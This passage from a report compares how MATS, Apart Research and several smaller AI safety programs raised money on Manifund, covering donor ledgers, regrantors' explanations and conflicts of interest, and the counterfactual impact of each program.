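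Adding up jobs also only makes sense if every job does some good, which the organisers themselves don't believe. Their list includes a job at OpenAI, but they say they consider positions there net negative and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies building artificial general intelligence. By their own standard, at least one of the 43 jobs should count against the camp.

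## How MATS, Apart Research and smaller programs fared on Manifund

MATS has raised $290,323 on Manifund, almost twice what AI Safety Camp raised there for three editions. Apart Research raised about $135,000 in a single campaign. Like the camp, both relied on a few large gifts. Several smaller programs got everything they asked for from one regrantor, who usually explained the decision in writing.

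### MATS

MATS is a ten-week program in Berkeley, and some participants stay on for a four-month extension. Ryan Kidd, who runs the program, opened its Manifund page in October 2023 to ask for general support. MATS told donors that each place in the program cost about $35,000, excluding staff time.

Kidd's public ledger lists 43 gifts to MATS. The two largest, $150,000 and $80,000, make up 79% of the total. The 31 gifts of $500 or less add up to $4,038. A gift of $1,040 probably came from a survey by the software company AE Studio, in which 26 respondents each chose to send $40 to MATS.

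Many of the small gifts arrived in autumn 2024, during a matching round that used quadratic funding. This system gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts, so even $10 can bring in matching money. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, said that through MATS he had supervised many more people than he could have on his own. He made only a token donation because he thought MATS needed too much money for the round to make much difference.

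The ledger doesn't name the large donors. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor and another MATS mentor, also gave. Manifund later wrote that it was less excited by his grant to MATS than by his grants to the people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less well known. It expects large funders to already know about any organisation that has raised more than $1 million. Tristan Hume, a regrantor from Anthropic, praised the people he had met at MATS. According to Manifund, he cited Marius Hobbhahn, whose research there informed the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team and who later co-founded Apollo Research. Hobbhahn is one of the program's best-known alumni, so his career is weak evidence of what an additional scholar would achieve.

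In 2024 Kidd reported that Manifund's donors had paid for 8.5 additional scholars in the winter 2023–24 program, at $22,400 each. He evidently divided the $190,178 he had withdrawn by then by the cost of a place, since 8.5 places come to $190,400. By late 2024 he put the number of additional scholars at about 11. All these costs are well below the $50,000 that Linda Linsefors had guessed when she compared MATS with the camp.

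The estimate of 11 scholars assumes that nobody else would have paid for their places. Kidd's updates partly support this. He said that the winter program no longer seemed short of money, then that more mentors had come forward and it was short again. MATS also had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and expected to accept 3% to 5% of them, so it could easily have filled more places. But a larger funder might have paid for the 11 places, and Kidd didn't say who the additional scholars were or what they did afterwards.

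MATS had much larger sources of money than Manifund throughout. Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 towards the winter 2023–24 program, nearly four times what Manifund's donors gave. In May 2025 it awarded MATS $23,648,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. At that rate, MATS gets as much from Open Philanthropy every nine days as it has raised on Manifund in three years. Since that award, MATS has received only three more gifts through Manifund, worth $340 in total.

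### Regrantors' conflicts of interest

Kidd is also a regrantor and uses the same Manifund account for both roles. The site's rules would allow him to fund his own program, but according to the ledger, he hasn't. His withdrawals equal the gifts to MATS to the dollar, so he withdrew none of his regranting budget. Grantable, a database of charitable grants, lists $279,583 from Manifund to MATS in 2024, which is the sum of his first three withdrawals.

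His indirect conflicts are harder to avoid. In early 2024 he gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. In the statement Manifund published with the grant, he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, that one of its founders had been a MATS scholar, and that Catalyze wanted to use a London office whose board he sat on. He also pointed out that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. A grant that helps those alumni start organisations could therefore make MATS look better.

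Kidd had been less cautious a few months earlier, when he gave $20,000 to a research project led by Jesse Hoogland, another former MATS scholar. He mentioned the connection but wrote that he didn't consider it a conflict of interest. When he later offered to pay for part of a study of AI safety organisations' impact, he listed his own roles in the field and asked the researcher to publish the main results in a database so that others could spot discrepancies.

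Such ties can also lead regrantors to good projects. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed past grants for the charity and named Hoogland's project as one of the best. Four regrantors gave it $143,200. The main one, Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew things about him that other donors didn't. The project grew into an organisation called Timaeus, which later received $500,000 from SFF. Hoogland believed that the early public support had helped him get that grant.

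Richardson was less enthusiastic about a $250,000 grant that Dan Hendrycks made to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. A donor who admires that organisation can give to it directly, whereas regranting is meant for donors who trust an expert to find other people's work. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, saying the project was only a couple of weeks old and that another of his grants would have been a fairer example. Nanda made a grant that falls somewhere between these two cases in May 2026, when he gave $19,000 to the project "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", apparently the work of scholars he was mentoring.

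### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, which it calls research sprints, online and at more than 50 sites around the world. It helps participants with the best ideas develop them in a four-week program. Some then join a three-to-six-month fellowship to write a paper for publication. The work is part-time and remote, so people in the middle of another career can take part. By spring 2025 Apart Research counted 42 sprints with more than 3,500 participants, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 26 placements at other organisations.

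Apart Research had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months, from SFF, Open Philanthropy and a smaller AI safety fund, but that money was due to run out in June 2025. Apart asked Manifund's donors for $954,800 to cover a full year's budget, including $691,200 for eight staff, and told them what smaller totals would pay for.

| Total raised | What Apart would do |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Cut staff and all programs, but keep developing automated tools |
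| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

Apart's minimum was only $10,000, less than four days of its planned budget, so it could have raised that much and still had to shut down most of its work. AI Safety Camp's minimums were much closer to the cost of doing something useful.

The first ten donors pledged between $10 and $60 each, totaling $346. Four regrantors then gave $115,000 of the roughly $135,000 Apart raised on the site. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, gave $100,000, Kidd $10,000, Gavin Leech $5,000, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere $50. Without Ngo's money, the campaign would have ended far below even the $120,000 level.

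Ngo explained his $100,000 grant to Apart in one sentence. According to Manifund, he thought building a culture of hands-on experimentation was "probably the best way to do AI safety outreach" and that Apart had done it very well. He didn't discuss the budget, the other funders or what would happen if he gave less. Kidd wrote several hundred words about grants a tenth of that size, so larger grants didn't always come with longer explanations.

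On Manifund, Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, compared Apart with other programs that bring newcomers into the field, including AI Safety Camp. He noted that three of the four groups he named also struggled to get money from institutions. He wanted such a program to have technically knowledgeable leaders, a friendly and thoughtful culture, practical research and many participants. He thought Apart had all of these, but was less sure that it had won over people in machine learning, safety or governance. He also wondered whether showing a target of nearly $1 million put people off by making their donations look small, though he thought showing it was honest. A commenter on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser had the same worry about its $300,000 goal.

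#### Counterfactual impact and the change of chief executive

Donors had questioned Apart's counterfactual impact during an earlier appeal in the winter of 2023–24. One reviewer asked how anyone could know that a participant who later got a research position at Oxford wouldn't have found something just as good without Apart. The reviewer also wondered whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient.

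Apart answered on Manifund that a peer-reviewed paper is close to essential for a research career, and that its fellows were much less likely to publish one without help. Fellows had told Apart that their job interviews were mostly about the research they had done there, which supports the first claim. Apart conceded that evidence for the second was "harder to come by" and relied on what fellows believed. It also said that it finds talented people at its sprints whom other funders would overlook, which is a good reason not to give all the money to individuals who already have a track record.

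In the 2025 appeal, Apart cited an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who attended one of its hackathons in March 2024 and then joined the research organisation METR, "largely because of our event". This is more specific than a count of alumni jobs, but it concerns one person out of more than 3,500. Neither Apart nor the camp has compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part.

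The fundraiser also coincided with a change of leadership. Esben Kran, Apart's co-founder, was starting Seldon, a for-profit company that supports AI security start-ups. The Apart team told Austin Chen on Manifund that Kran had become chairman of the board and would serve as interim chief executive until he and the other leaders found a replacement. It described Seldon as a sister organisation with a distinct purpose, which explained how the work would be divided. But donors were still being asked to fund a year of work before Apart had chosen a permanent chief executive.

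The team also told Chen that it was reorganising. It planned more frequent sprints and quarterly research workshops, and was rethinking its academic work in light of its own impact evaluations. Apart had enough money to continue most of its programs for a while. By July 2025 it had raised $619,921 towards its goal, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised*. The wiki attributes all of it to Manifund, but the figure comes from the counter on Apart's own website, which includes money from other sources.

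That total would pay for nearly eight months of the planned budget. Even without Ngo's $100,000, it would have passed the $477,400 that Apart needed to last until the end of 2025. His grant was decisive on Manifund but probably not for Apart's survival, unless his public support persuaded others to give. In Richardson's review, Chen had said it was a poor use of the scheme for a single regrantor to make large grants to established organisations with plenty of money. Ngo's grant was large and Apart was established, but Apart was about to run out of money.

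### Smaller programs

Some of the clearest explanations come with much smaller grants. In December 2024 Kidd paid the entire $14,901 cost of TARA, a weekend course in Australia. TARA adapts ARENA, a month-long AI safety engineering course in the UK, for people who can't leave their jobs and travel. After talking with students and software engineers, Kidd was convinced they wanted such a course. He also knew that about 12 Australians had been through MATS and done well. The cost was at most $596 per participant, which implies about 25 places.

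Kidd also raised concerns that the course still had no teaching assistant and that its graduates might make AI systems more powerful instead of safer. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AI Safety ANZ, the Australian and New Zealand group behind the course. Two months later he gave the same group $5,167 to keep a Sydney office open for two months, and warned that it would soon need a larger funder. His ties to Australia are a source of bias, but they also let him judge the applicants better than most funders could.

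Kidd was less sure of his judgement about PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety and now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. He gave it $25,000 in autumn 2024, its funding minimum, to give other donors time to consider it. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he argued that MATS was poorly suited to training people who develop new research directions, because it is short and selects scholars to fit established mentors' preferences. He thought PIBBSS could support riskier ideas that the large funders were moving away from. But he admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research and hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. He also thought it would probably have found the money elsewhere. Leech gave another $25,000 in December 2025. The 2025 fellowship had 17 fellows in residence, according to Manifund.

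Kidd granted Catalyze $15,000 to cover three months of spending, at about $5,000 a month, while it sought money from a larger funder. He thought the field needed more organisations to employ the people that training programs produce, and he saw nobody else trying to start an incubator for such organisations. His main reservation was that two of Catalyze's three leaders had little experience of building an organisation. He recommended a small trial before a full program.

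The Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship raised $70,000 in June 2025, all from regrantors. Nanda gave $60,000 and Chen gave $10,000. Nanda thought the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks" of the existing funding system, so there was no adverse selection in supporting it. He meant that other funders hadn't examined and rejected the project, which would have been a warning sign. Adverse selection was a concern for AI Safety Camp, which several funders had turned down.

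Ngo apparently considered a much smaller grant more carefully than the one to Apart. He told the organisers of a theoretical alignment research program that choosing "decent team players" was a bad way to find outstanding scientists. He also said they should present the problem as interesting instead of trying to convince people that it is hard. According to Manifund, he offered $5,000 to $10,000 if they could expect strong candidates. The program was probably the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar, to which he gave $5,000 in March 2026.

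Local groups have generally raised little. BAIS, which offers AI safety researchers cheap office space in Serbia, raised about $10,500, according to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*. BAIS promotes Serbia's visa rules, which are convenient for Chinese and Russian researchers. Chen gave $5,000 to Safe AI Germany in March 2026, and Kidd gave $1,609 to AI Safety Nepal that summer.

### How the programs compare

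Regrantors were most willing to pay the full cost when a program needed a small sum for something specific, such as a course or two months of rent. This doesn't show that the camp would have done better with a smaller request. Small budgets are easier to fill whatever the quality of the project, and Kidd already knew the people behind several of these programs. Manifund's index of regrants also leaves out projects that received nothing from regrantors, so it can't show how many similar requests failed.

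MATS received most of its money between late 2023 and mid-2024, while Apart ran its campaign in mid-2025, shortly after a new group of regrantors had received their budgets. Kidd's own budget grew fivefold between 2023 and 2024, which he gave as one of his reasons for a $39,000 grant to an AI safety textbook. Apart raised more than three times as much elsewhere as it did on Manifund, and MATS received far more from Open Philanthropy than through Manifund. There are too few programs to separate the effects of quality, timing, personal connections and the size of the request.

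| Program | Sum requested | Raised on Manifund | From regrantors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | General support, at up to $35,000 per scholar | $290,323 | Hubinger gave, but the total share is unclear | About 11 more scholars, by its own estimate |
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 to $313,000 per edition | $153,938 over three editions | Unclear, and none between April 2025 and June 2026 | Passed its minimum all three times |
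| Apart Research | $954,800 | About $135,000 | 85% | Had $619,921 from all sources by July 2025 |
| Asterisk fellowship | A sum that Nanda offered to cover in full | $70,000 | 100% | Funded within a month |
| PIBBSS | At least $25,000 | At least $50,000 | $50,000 from Kidd and Leech | Hosted 17 fellows in 2025 |
| Catalyze Impact | About $5,000 per month | At least $15,000 | $15,000 from Kidd | Three months of running costs |
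| TARA | $14,901 | $14,901 | 100% | Money for about 25 places |
| Sydney office | $5,167 for two months | $5,167 | 100% | Two months of rent |
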